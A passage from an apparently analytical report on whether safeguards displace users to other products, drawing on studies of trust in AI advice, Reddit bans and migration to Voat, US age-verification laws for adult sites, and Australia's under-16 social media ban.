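Experience can also make people more careful. *The Impact of ChatGPT on Reliance on AI Advice*, a master's thesis (Kaur, 2023), reports two studies in which people with more experience of ChatGPT were better at relying on its advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Seeing ChatGPT make a mistake led people to check it more. Kaur suggests that practice with ChatGPT and other tools could improve people's judgement of AI advice. If that skill transferred between products, it would help protect users who switch, but the thesis mainly describes improvements in how people use ChatGPT itself.

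*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people's trust in an AI assistant was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. Participants answered hard questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one.

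This complicates the idea that users carry trust from a good chatbot to a bad one. If people trust almost any chatbot at first, first-time users may rely on the bad one as much as people who come from a better one. Even after months with an accurate chatbot, users may also learn little about its accuracy if they rarely find out whether its answers were right. Emotional disclosure could work differently, because the girl can tell at once whether a reply comforts her. That may be enough to form a habit of confiding, although feeling comforted doesn't mean the reply was safe.

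### Drivers who lose their assistance

Driving offers a closer parallel to a habit that becomes dangerous when protection disappears. A driver who gets used to a car that keeps itself in its lane may pay less attention to steering, even later in a car without that feature. *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems* (Miller, 2018) used a suitable design for testing this, measuring people's driving in a simulator before, during and after they used a lane-keeping system. The before-and-after comparison matters most, because the system is absent both times and any change must come from the driver. Simulator research on automated convoys, in which vehicles travel very close together, found such a change. People followed the vehicle ahead more closely after they took back control.

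Studies on real roads last longer but usually make a different comparison. DBusiness reports a study by Virginia Tech and the AAA Foundation, the research arm of an American motoring organisation. The researchers analysed video of drivers who owned cars with assistance features and drivers who borrowed such cars for four weeks. The owners were more likely to drive distracted when the features were on than when they were off. AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time* describes another study, in which 30 drivers who had never used automation drove with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

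The owners' behaviour suggests that people adjust when they know the protection is gone, which could be mildly reassuring, but it does not rule out carry-over. The owners might still have been more distracted without assistance than before they bought the car, or than similar drivers who never had assistance. Drivers also usually know whether lane keeping is on, whereas people who open a new chatbot cannot see whether it will detect a crisis, so they have less reason to change their behaviour.

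### Different levels of trust can still move together

The review *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) concludes that trust in AI is specific to each agent. It cites a survey of 48,340 people around the world, who trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. It also cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, in which a system's performance predicted trust in automated vehicles more strongly than trust in social robots and chatbots. The review's conclusion appears to conflict with the finding that one AI's misconduct makes people think worse of all AIs.

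Most of the conflict comes from treating levels of trust and changes in trust as the same thing. Someone can trust a medical system more than a chatbot and still lose some trust in both after reading about a scandal. The evidence in the review compares trust in different kinds of AI at one time, so it does not show whether experience with one changes trust in another. People may also distinguish between broad kinds of AI, such as medical systems and killer drones, but not between products that are much more alike, such as a companion service and a general-purpose chatbot.

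Everett and colleagues note that people often act differently from what they report, which is another reason to be cautious about trust ratings. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, yet changed their minds by similar amounts after hearing either. The students in the smart-home experiment showed a similar gap between trust and use. So the large effects on ratings in the oxygen mask and malicious software experiments may not reliably predict whether people would check an AI's answer or share a secret with it.

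### An experiment that would measure carry-over

To test carry-over directly, researchers would randomly assign people to different first chatbots, give everyone the same second chatbot and compare how they behave with the second one. None of the experiments above does this, and none measures whether people who confide in one chatbot go on to confide in another, though such a study may exist.

A workable version could have three groups of adults. For six weeks, one group would use an ordinary commercial chatbot, and another would use the same chatbot with extra safeguards, such as warnings on doubtful answers and more careful responses to distress. This way, nobody would have less protection than an ordinary commercial chatbot provides. The third group would receive no chatbot, to show how people behave without this experience. Everyone would then use a second chatbot, under a different name,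 for two weeks.

During those two weeks, participants would ask the second chatbot for help with a set of tasks in which the researchers had planted some wrong answers. The software would record whether people opened a source or looked elsewhere before accepting an answer. To measure disclosure, the chatbot would ask everyone the same open questions, for instance about a difficult week, and raters who did not know the groups would score how personal the replies were. Users' accounts of changing companions could help researchers choose the questions. Planting bad advice in a crisis would be unethical, so the second chatbot would have to respond safely to anyone in distress. The experiment would therefore measure only how far people expose themselves to harm.

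If people who had used the more guarded chatbot first checked fewer of the second chatbot's answers than people who had used the ordinary one, the safeguards would have made them complacent. If they checked more, the warnings would have taught them lasting caution. Equal results in all three groups would be harder to interpret, because Jones and colleagues' findings suggest that nearly everyone might trust the second chatbot from the start. To make such a result clearer, researchers could measure beforehand how often participants check answers, and give half of each group regular feedback on the first chatbot's accuracy. They could also give some participants a second chatbot with the first one's name and voice, to test whether the separation Lopez and colleagues found among voice assistants applies here.

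The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 50% of one group and 40% of another check a planted error. With one error per person, researchers would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Planting several errors per person would reduce the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because the same person tends to make similar decisions.

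Some people would also quit during the first six weeks, and those who dislike safeguards might be the most likely to quit the guarded chatbot. If researchers analysed only the people who stayed, they could lose the users most at risk and mistake their absence for an effect of the safeguards. They should therefore follow everyone they assigned, including those who quit. Asking those who quit what they used instead would also give a small-scale estimate of displacement.

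## Social media bans and the users who moved to other platforms

Most of what researchers know about people who move between online products comes from social media. Reddit, a discussion site made up of user-run communities called subreddits, began closing communities for harassment in 2015 and closed about 2,000 in 2020 alone. Many of their members moved to sites with looser rules. Because these users posted publicly on both sites, researchers could compare what they did before and after the move.

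### How researchers follow people between sites

*The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) sorts each user's posts into four sets, according to whether they were made inside or outside the moderated space and before or after the ban. Its dataset covers 25 bans, quarantines and post removals on Reddit, with 339,125 users. An evaluation of a single product can use only the two sets from inside the moderated space. When a company closes a whole community, there is no later activity inside it to measure, so researchers depend on what they can find elsewhere.

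Most studies identify users who moved by looking for the same username on both sites. This method misses people who changed their names, and the users it finds are unusually active. On r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, users whose names reappeared on its successor site had averaged 127 posts in the 120 days before the move, compared with 37 for all users. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) used better links for 1,588 verified users of Gettr, a Twitter clone popular with the far right, who had declared that they were also on Twitter. In a manual check, 95% of these links were correct.

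People's statements about moving are weaker evidence. *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) tracked users who announced they were leaving X, and only about 20% stopped posting there. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) tested whether software could identify messages about migration on Voat, a Reddit clone with little moderation. One person checked the results by reading 609 messages. Only about 20% of the messages the software flagged were about moving between platforms, and it found only 13% of the messages that were.

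Talk of migration and activity on the new site can even move in opposite directions. In the 90 days after Reddit banned r/FatPeopleHate, a community for mocking overweight people, activity in the corresponding part of Voat rose to 46,750 messages, from 180 in the 90 days before, while the share of messages about migrating fell from 3.8% to 0.6%. That share alone would have suggested that interest in moving was fading. The angry posts about filters on Character.AI and Replika may be a similarly unreliable measure of how many users move.

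### Two communities that left Reddit

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) studied r/The_Donald and r/Incels, a community of self-described involuntary celibates. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. Leaders of both communities set up their own websites and urged members to follow. The study compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after, leaving out 15 days on either side because activity was erratic then.

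| Immediate change in daily activity (as a share of the earlier average) | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | −14,416 (−55%) | −2,651 (−73%) |
| Active users | −4,774 (−65%) | −777 (−116%) |
| Newcomers | −78 (−30%) | −215 (−150%) |
| Posts per active user | +1.1 (+31%) | +7.4 (+123%) |

Some of the falls exceed 100% because they are measured against r/Incels' average activity over the four months before the ban. The subreddit had been growing, so by the time of the ban its activity was well above that average and could fall by more than 100% of it.

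Posts per user rose, as the last row shows, because the people who moved had already been the heaviest posters. The bans don't appear to have spurred them to post more. Users from r/The_Donald who could be matched by username typically posted 43% less on the new site than they had on Reddit, and those from r/Incels 31% less.

The content changed substantially only in the r/The_Donald community. The researchers measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to be so rude or disrespectful that people leave the discussion. They looked at posts that mentioned the community's usual targets, such as Democrats or feminism. After r/The_Donald moved, the toxic share of these posts rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. Among matched users who had posted something toxic on both sites, the toxic share of their posts rose by about 32%,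 so the increase was not only due to which users moved. They also used words like "we" and "us" 20% more, which the researchers treat as a sign of stronger group identity. Changes in toxicity among former r/Incels members were not statistically significant, although matched users' language became about 10% more hostile on a separate word count.

### Arrivals on Voat

Other communities moved to Voat, which already had users. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, compared r/FatPeopleHate with r/GreatAwakening, a QAnon conspiracy community that Reddit banned in 2018. They assumed that the surge of new accounts in the matching Voat communities in the six months after each ban came from Reddit users. On that assumption, about 49% of r/GreatAwakening's 24,569 users joined Voat, as did 19% of r/FatPeopleHate's 70,739.

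An estimated 59% of the QAnon users who joined Voat, and 80% of those from r/FatPeopleHate, also kept using Reddit. Only 20% of r/GreatAwakening's users and 4% of r/FatPeopleHate's left Reddit for Voat. If chatbot users behave similarly, partial migration will be more common than a complete switch, and users will have many opportunities to carry habits from the new product back to the old one.

People with the same username on Reddit and Voat were more toxic on Voat. The toxic share of their comments rose from 28% to 36% for r/GreatAwakening and from 25% to 35% for r/FatPeopleHate. The classifier also counted obscene language aimed at nobody as toxic, so some of the increase may be swearing on a site that allowed it. Activity per person generally fell, but the most active 1% of QAnon users who had left Reddit altogether posted more than before.

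The QAnon users also rebuilt part of their social network. Of the pairs of users who had commented on the same posts on Reddit, 16.7% did so again on Voat, which is more than expected by chance. Among r/FatPeopleHate users, the figure was 9.4%, which chance could explain. Monti and colleagues suggest that sharing a belief gave users more reason to stay together than sharing a taste for insults.

The worked example with products A and B assumed that newcomers do not affect the people already using B, but that assumption was probably wrong for Voat. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) covers six Voat communities on ordinary subjects such as gaming, funny posts and technology. The communities' average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018, while toxicity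 in Reddit's r/funny stayed flat.

Newcomers made up 60–80% of active users in most periods, but in most months fewer than 5% of them became as well connected as the top tenth of existing users. The communities seem to have changed because so many people arrived, rather than because a few became influential. Voat's technology community was barely more toxic than its Reddit counterpart over the whole period, perhaps because people kept to the subject. Tomašević and colleagues could not tell which newcomers came from banned communities, and Voat's loose rules might have made the site more toxic even without those users.

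### Effects back on Reddit

*Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (Russo, Verginer and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence of spillover back to the first product. The researchers started with 69,970 people who had posted more than ten times in r/The_Donald, r/Incels or r/GenderCritical, a trans-exclusionary feminist community. After each ban, some of them posted both on Reddit and on the community's new website. The researchers identified 1,478 such "co-active" users by username: 1,016 from r/The_Donald, 286 from r/Incels and 176 from r/GenderCritical.

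The researchers paired each co-active user with someone from the same community who, as far as they could tell, posted only on Reddit. Before the ban, the two users in each pair had similar toxicity, used a similar range of subreddits and held similar positions in the community's network, among other things. The researchers then used a difference-in-differences design, subtracting the Reddit-only group's change in behaviour on Reddit from before to after the ban from the co-active group's change. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference is the effect of using the new site.

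Both groups became more toxic on Reddit after the bans, but the increase was larger among co-active users. The extra increase was 23% for r/The_Donald, 41% for r/GenderCritical and 20% for r/Incels. Co-active users from r/The_Donald and r/Incels also turned more to subreddits that resembled the banned one. Among those from r/Incels, the share of Reddit posts made in such subreddits rose from 15% to 50%. Co-active users from r/GenderCritical showed no clear shift of this kind, possibly because Reddit closed many similar communities on the same day.

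The timing weakens the causal claim. Only 10% of co-active users first posted on the new site in the first seven weeks after the ban, and 84% did so in weeks 8 to 12. For r/The_Donald, the extra toxicity grew roughly on that schedule, from 2.3 points in the first four weeks to 6.6 in the last period (the average score before the ban was about 13). But for r/Incels the gap was already 8.3 points in the first four weeks and did not grow, and for r/GenderCritical it started at 7.7 and reached 10.3. Most of the difference in those two communities therefore appeared before most people had posted on the new site. They may already have been reading it, or the ban may have angered some people more than others, so that they became harsher on Reddit at once and looked for a new site later. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between people, but that does not rule out different reactions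 to the ban.

The effect on Reddit as a whole was probably small. Russo and colleagues found that about 9% of the former r/The_Donald members they could classify were active on both Reddit and the new site. If everyone posted equally often, a 23% increase in those users' toxicity would raise the whole group's toxicity by about 2%. The true figure could be several times higher, since some people labelled Reddit-only may have used the new site under another name.

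A study of a much wider set of bans also suggests that the worst reactions come from a minority. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) examined Reddit's closure of more than 2,000 communities in 2020. It found that 15.6% of the affected users left Reddit and that those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but about 5% of users became much more toxic.

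Mekacher and colleagues found that people with accounts on both Twitter and the fringe platform Gettr were more toxic on Twitter (median score 0.09) than on Gettr (0.04). They were more toxic when they mentioned other accounts, especially those they seemed to disagree with, and Gettr had few political opponents. This suggests that the same person can behave differently depending on who else is present. Toxicity on Gettr also barely changed the longer people used it. These findings complicate the idea that people pick up bad behaviour on a fringe site and bring it back. The study covered verified accounts, often of public figures, so ordinary users may differ.

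### Removing a whole site, or one person

Data on posts leave out people who only read. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using data from paid volunteers who had tracking software on their computers or phones. Parler was a social network associated with the far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February. The researchers compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites.

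The chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones. Their chance of visiting another fringe site, such as Gab or Rumble, rose by 10.9 and 15.9 points. Overall use of fringe sites, including Parler, did not change significantly. These figures count days of use, not hours, so they do not give a diversion ratio. They do suggest a far higher one than the 6% of Facebook time that went to Instagram and Snapchat when Goodman and colleagues paid people to cut back. Political unrest was unusually high during this period, which may have made people more eager to find a replacement.

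Parler is also an example of a fringe site that improved. According to *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023), existing users became less toxic after the site tightened its rules. Some users may have moved on to other fringe sites, but the result illustrates that harm after a move depends partly on the destination's safeguards, which can change.

The strongest evidence for bans concerns individuals. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) studied 165 bans of 101 influencers, including politicians and conspiracy theorists. It measured attention through Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which do not depend on where an influencer posts. It used influencers whom platforms banned later to estimate what would have happened without a ban. After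 12 months, bans had reduced Google searches by 63% and Wikipedia views by 43%. The effect was about 58% smaller for the most famous third of influencers. Temporary bans also reduced attention.

Searches mainly reflect the general public's curiosity. A devoted follower who already reads an influencer's channel on Telegram, a messaging app, doesn't need to search for them. An influencer could therefore lose most casual attention but keep a loyal core of followers, which is close to what happened to r/The_Donald.

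### Fewer people, more extreme on average

The results are easier to reconcile when we consider what each study measured. Communities and influencers banned from large platforms lose much of their audience, especially casual users and newcomers who would have found them by chance. The people who followed them to other platforms were more committed from the start, and some also became more toxic. The average member of a community can therefore become more extreme even while the community produces less toxic material. Parler was different because its users had already sought out a fringe site, so closing it did not cut off a mainstream source of recruits. Its users could also easily switch to several similar sites that were still online.

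Just after r/The_Donald moved, posts were at 45% of their earlier average and the toxic share was 1.42 times as high. Multiplying the two suggests that toxic posts fell to roughly 64% of their earlier level, a drop of about a third. This assumes the toxicity figure applies to all posts, though it was measured only on posts about the community's usual targets. The fall may also have been temporary. Daily posts on the new site rose by about 121 each day, fast enough to return to their old level within four months. However, much of that growth came after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, and there was no upward trend when those weeks were excluded.

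In the Voat figures, a person whose share of toxic comments rises from 28% to 36% still writes fewer toxic comments if they post less than 78% as often as before. For a rise from 25% to 35%, the threshold is 71%. Many people probably fell below these thresholds because activity dropped overall, but the most active QAnon users clearly did not.

Bans from Reddit probably reduced the total amount of toxic posting, at least for a few months, even after allowing for spillover back to Reddit. It is much less certain that they reduced harm. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in their study of r/The_Donald and r/Incels, acknowledge that nobody knows whether half as many posts from users who are each 10% more toxic would be an improvement. That would be an improvement if harm depended on the number of insults people read. But a small group that plans harassment or violence could do more damage than a large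 one that mostly complains, and none of these studies measured what people did offline.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

These communities did harm largely through contact between people. Members recruited newcomers, encouraged one another and harassed outsiders. Most chatbot use is private, and the person most at risk is usually the user, so some of the dangers seen on Voat do not arise. New arrivals may have made Voat's general communities worse for existing users, but if the fifteen-year-old moves to a companion service, she does not make its replies worse for everyone else. The worked example's assumption that newcomers do not affect existing users is therefore reasonable for most chatbots. Exceptions are possible, for instance where a company trains its model on users' conversations or lets users publish characters for others to talk to.

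Privacy also removes a source of protection. The bans reduced toxic posting largely because the new sites had fewer people to talk to, and people who post to an empty forum soon lose interest. A companion chatbot replies just as quickly and warmly with a thousand users as with a million. People who switch chatbots therefore have less reason to cut back, and the drop in activity that offset the rise in toxicity on the new sites may not happen. The diversion ratio in the break-even condition could therefore be higher for chatbots than for online communities.

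Evidence from Gettr suggests that people are more likely to stay on a new platform when they cannot return to the old one. On an average day, 53% of the users banned from Twitter were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of those who still had a Twitter account. The podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr in January 2022, bringing many followers, and quit ten days later. Many users then left, but most of those banned from Twitter stayed. By analogy, a chatbot that adds a safeguard and stays open may lose people only briefly, while one that closes or excludes a whole group of users may lose them permanently to the alternative. The analogy is imperfect because Twitter could draw people back with its large audience, whereas a careful chatbot would have to offer better answers.

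The finding most likely to apply to chatbots is that the most committed users are the ones who move. This can happen without contact between users, because someone who talks to a companion chatbot for hours every day has more reason to look for a replacement than someone who tried it twice. If heavy users are also more vulnerable, the people who move will be at higher risk than average, as in the case where a safeguard on product A raised total harm from 2.0 to 3.5 incidents.

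The finding that toxicity rose is harder to apply to AI. People on fringe sites may have become more toxic because others approved of it or because moderators no longer stopped them. A chatbot that agrees with everything could have a similar influence, but insults aimed at other people are a poor measure of a user's despair or dependence. The banned communities were also unusual because their members had repeatedly broken Reddit's rules, whereas age-based restrictions on social media apply regardless of what a person has posted. Many of these members resented moderation and chose their next site because it had little, unlike a teenager who follows a friend's recommendation to a companion service.

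Some chatbot users do talk to one another, however. *Technically Love* analyses Reddit posts by people who discuss their AI companions in public, and such forums are an obvious place to recommend a less restricted service or share ways around a filter. Users could then move in groups, as the Reddit communities did, even though each would use the new product alone.

Tracking software on people's devices is the research method that would transfer best to AI. It could show whether someone who stops using one chatbot opens another, goes back to the first or uses both, without relying on usernames or on what people say they will do. It would not show whether people confided more in the new chatbot or stopped checking its answers. To study that, researchers would need volunteers to share conversations from both products, including some from before the move.

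## Laws that restricted access to adult sites and social media

When a law blocks some people from using a product but not others, researchers can compare the two groups to learn what the blocked group does instead. American states have created such a comparison by requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and Australia has created a weaker one by banning social media accounts for under-16s. The American laws have produced better measurements because economists had tracking data from people's devices that showed which sites they opened after losing access to their usual one.

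### Pornhub closed and its rivals stayed open

In January 2023, Louisiana became the first American state to make pornography sites verify that visitors are at least 18, for example through government-issued identification or credit card details. Another 24 states followed, mostly with laws modelled on Louisiana's. Sites that don't comply can face large fines.

Pornhub, the largest adult site, responded by blocking all users, including adults, in almost every state that passed such a law. It remains available in Louisiana, where an outside company checks ages for it, and in Ohio, where it argues that the law does not require it to comply. Its two largest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, carried on without age checks. Their parent company is Czech, and it was unclear whether American states could sue foreign firms. Pornhub's parent is foreign too, but Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online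 Activity Be Regulated?*, suspect that Pornhub's fame and earlier scandals over child abuse material made it more cautious. Florida and other states have since sued the two rivals.

People in the blocked states therefore lost direct access to one well-known product, while close substitutes stayed free and open to anyone. They could also keep using Pornhub through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

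### Following 550,000 people

Brown and colleagues used records from January 2022 to December 2024 from Comscore, a company that measures online audiences by rewarding people for installing tracking software. The panel had about 550,000 members. Comscore takes panellists' locations from their registered details, so when someone living in a state where Pornhub was blocked used a VPN to reach it, the data still included the visit and placed the person in that state.

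States lost access to Pornhub at different times, so the economists could use states that still had it to estimate what would have happened without a block. For each state that lost access, they took the 16 weeks before the block, the week it began and the eight weeks after. They compared devices there with devices in states that still had access at the end of that period, whether or not those states lost it later. They then stacked these comparisons and estimated an average effect with the difference-in-differences method that Russo and colleagues used for Reddit. Making a separate comparison for each state avoids a known error, in which states that are already blocked serve as the "unblocked" comparison for states that lose access later. Before the blocks, time on Pornhub had followed similar trends in both groups, which supports the assumption that it would have continued to do so without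 the blocks.

In the second month after a block, the average device spent 0.76 fewer minutes a week on Pornhub, a fall of 54%. (The minutes are few because two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site.) Time on all adult sites fell by about 0.5 minutes a week, or 8%. The percentages differ so much mainly because most time on adult sites was spent elsewhere even before the block. But even in minutes, the fall on Pornhub alone overstates the overall fall by about half.

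Pornhub's own records would have been even more misleading, because Pornhub locates visitors by IP address, which VPNs disguise. Someone who used a VPN to get around the block would look like a new visitor from another state or country. A chatbot company that closed its service to one region would have the same problem, and could easily mistake users who evaded the block for people who had stopped using the service.

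### What happened to every 100 hours

To see where the time went, Brown and colleagues checked by hand how the 25 largest adult sites had responded to the laws. These sites accounted for about three-quarters of all time on adult sites. They counted a site as compliant if it restricted access in any way, whether by blocking users in a state or checking ages.

| What happened to time on the 25 largest sites | Minutes per device per week | Out of every 100 hours before |
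|---|---|---|
| It was already on noncompliant sites | 2.29 | 50 |
| It continued on compliant sites, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 | 30 |
| It moved from compliant to noncompliant sites | 0.49 | 10 |
| It left these sites | 0.49 | 10 |

The laws did not affect half of the time, because people already spent it on sites that ignored them. Of the 50 hours that people had spent on compliant sites, they kept spending 30 there by evading the laws, and only 20 moved elsewhere.

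The economists could not observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time that people in blocked states still spent on compliant sites. Some of that time may have other explanations, such as people opening Pornhub and reading the notice that had replaced it. Such visits should become rarer as people learn about the block, but the time spent on Pornhub hardly changed after the first week.

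Almost all of the time that moved went to XVideos and XNXX. The panel data covered more than 200,000 smaller adult sites, and the economists found no meaningful shift towards them. When Reddit banned communities and some of their members went to Voat, those communities needed a site that would accept them, whereas a Pornhub user who wanted a similar video could just open the next most popular site, which many probably knew already. The students who lost Instagram in Aridor's experiment also turned mostly to apps they already used. Researchers looking for people who leave a chatbot may therefore want to start with the other large chatbots, including any those people already have on their phones, rather than with the most dangerous product available.

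It is harder to tell how people spent the 10 hours that adult sites lost. Time on TikTok and Reddit, which both carry some adult content, seems to have risen, while time on X did not. These estimates are imprecise, and the changes on the three platforms add up to less than half of those 10 hours. People could have spent the rest on anything, including activities away from a screen.

### A measured diversion ratio

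Of the 20 hours that left compliant sites, 10 went to noncompliant ones, so the diversion ratio is 0.5. The ratio would be higher if some of the visits to TikTok and Reddit also replaced visits to Pornhub, though still below 0.75 by the estimates above. It would be lower if some of the 30 hours that appeared to continue through VPNs were only glances at Pornhub's notice, because more than 20 hours would then have left compliant sites.

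A ratio of 0.5 is far above the 0.06 that Goodman and colleagues measured for time moving from Facebook to Instagram and Snapchat, and not far below the 0.6 in the invented example of products A and B. With a ratio of 0.5 in that example, 100 of the 200 hours that leave product A go to product B, where they lead to 1.0 incidents. Another 0.8 incidents occur on A, so the total is 1.8, compared with 2.0 before the safeguard. With a ratio of 0.6, the safeguard did not reduce the total.

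The example assumed that the safeguard protected everyone who stayed on A, but the evidence from adult sites suggests that this can be badly wrong. Suppose that people evade the safeguard during half of the 800 hours they still spend on A. Those 400 hours keep the old rate and produce 0.8 incidents, while the other 400 produce 0.4. With the 1.0 on B, the total is 2.2, which is more than there would be without the safeguard. Evasion matters as much as displacement here, and a test that measured only how well the safeguard worked when it was active would miss both.

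The Pornhub block changed nothing for people who evaded it, because they reached the same site as before. For the hours that left, a ratio of 0.5 means that the block lowered total harm as long as an hour on the noncompliant sites was less than twice as harmful as an hour on the compliant ones. This assumes that leaving adult sites altogether does no harm. Brown and colleagues measured time, not harm, and they take no position on whether people were better off with less pornography. For adults, an hour on XVideos may differ little from an hour on Pornhub.

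The ratio is based on hours rather than people, so heavy users dominate it. Among devices that visited any adult site, the third with the heaviest use averaged 36.8 minutes a week, and the third with the lightest use averaged 0.13 minutes. The ratio is therefore more useful for estimating harm that grows with use, but it gives very little information about the typical visitor.

### The people the laws were meant for

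All the panellists were adults, so the ratio of 0.5 describes people who lost access as a side effect of laws aimed at children, and the economists had only indirect evidence about minors. Adults aged 18 to 24, the group closest to teenagers, were less likely to give up adult sites than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more. But on desktop computers, use fell more in households with children than in those without, which could mean that children sharing the family computer gave up more readily than adults did. Total time on adult sites fell by 15% or less in every group the economists examined.

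The data have other limits. Desktop computers made up 87% of the panel's devices, although Pornhub reports that about 92% of its American visits come from phones. The software also missed private browsing, which many people presumably use for adult sites. Private browsing doesn't hide a person's location, so it can't get around the block, but people who use it may react differently from those who don't. The estimates also stop eight weeks after each block. Habits that lasted that long could still fade, or a few more people could learn to use a VPN.

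Researchers also shouldn't treat 0.5 as an estimate for chatbots, which may be harder to replace than adult sites. Visitors lose little by switching between free video sites, which are very close substitutes. A companion service, however, may hold months of conversations that no rival has. That could make users less likely to accept a replacement, or more determined to regain access.

### Why search data exaggerate movement

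Other researchers studied the same laws without tracking individuals. Brown and colleagues describe two studies, Spencer (2025) and Lang and colleagues (2026), that used Google Trends, which measures how popular a search term is in a given place. Lang and colleagues found that searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51% and searches for the largest noncompliant one rose by 48.1%. Dividing the second figure by the first would give a diversion ratio of 0.94, which would suggest an almost complete transfer.

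The tracking data show much less movement. Time on the noncompliant sites rose by 0.49 minutes from 2.29 minutes, or about 21%. Even if XVideos and XNXX accounted for all of the increase, their combined time would have risen by only 28%.

There are several reasons for the gap. Google Trends shows relative popularity rather than the number of searches, so one site's percentage loss and another's percentage gain are not directly comparable. Pornhub was also the larger site, so a 48% rise for a smaller site would only partly offset a 48% fall for Pornhub. Searches are also a poor measure of use. Regular visitors to XVideos can type the address or open a bookmark, while people who have just lost access to Pornhub may have to search for an alternative, so newcomers account for a larger share of searches than of time spent on the site.

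VPNs distort the figures too, because Google Trends locates people by their internet address. If someone in a blocked state searches for Pornhub through a VPN, the search is counted somewhere else. This should have exaggerated the fall in searches, yet the 51% fall is close to the 54% fall in time spent that the tracking software recorded. Perhaps the effect was partly offset by people searching for Pornhub to find out why it had disappeared.

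Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared total visits to 24 adult sites in five states with the laws and ten without. They also found that people moved to noncompliant sites and that visits fell overall. All these studies found movement in the same direction, but only the tracking data can show how much there was. Search trends and app rankings would probably exaggerate displacement between chatbots similarly.

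### A safeguard that no law required

Pornhub lost visitors to its rivals before any state passed a law restricting access to adult sites. After a New York Times opinion article about child abuse material on the site, Pornhub removed every video from an unverified source. According to Brown and colleagues, Madio and colleagues (2026) found from website traffic that the removal sent users to competing adult sites.

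This resembles a new content filter on a chatbot more closely than the state blocks do, because the product stayed open to everyone but offered less of what some users wanted. It is good evidence that a company's own safeguard can cause displacement. But totals for each site do not track individuals, so they cannot be used to determine how much of the lost use stopped altogether rather than moved elsewhere.

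The comparison of hours also leaves out harm to people other than the viewers. Abusive videos harm the people in them, and removing a video from the largest site may help those people even if every viewer moves elsewhere. A companion chatbot's safeguards mostly protect its users, so they rarely have this benefit.

### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia's law covers many more products at once. Since 10 December 2025, social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, judged that the law applied to Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalties, and children can still see whatever a platform shows to people without accounts.

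The regulator is also running the largest study of the ban, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as its main academic partner. In November and December 2025, just before and around the start of the ban, it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. It plans to survey these families again after three, six, 12 and 24 months. The study also includes interviews, focus groups, administrative records and software that tracks smartphone use. One of its aims is to measure whether children replace social media with other activities, online or offline. Few evaluations of a law have included this question of displacement from the beginning.

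eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) presents the first results, from the survey of March and April 2026. The regulator questioned only about a quarter of the families at this stage, to avoid tiring them. The analysis compares the answers 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave before the ban and three months after it.

| Share of children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
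| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Reddit (restricted) | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Used Pinterest (not restricted) | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used BeReal (not restricted) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |

The usage figures cover the previous four weeks. All the changes were statistically significant, although for messaging and games the regulator tested the average frequency of use rather than the daily share. It found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions.

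Children used messaging, games, Pinterest and BeReal more after the ban, but they said they used social media about as often as before, so much of the new activity may have been in addition to social media rather than a replacement for it. Messaging rose only among girls, whose use of social media had not fallen. Boys reported using social media less often, but without a matching rise in messaging. More children also used Reddit, even though the ban covered it.

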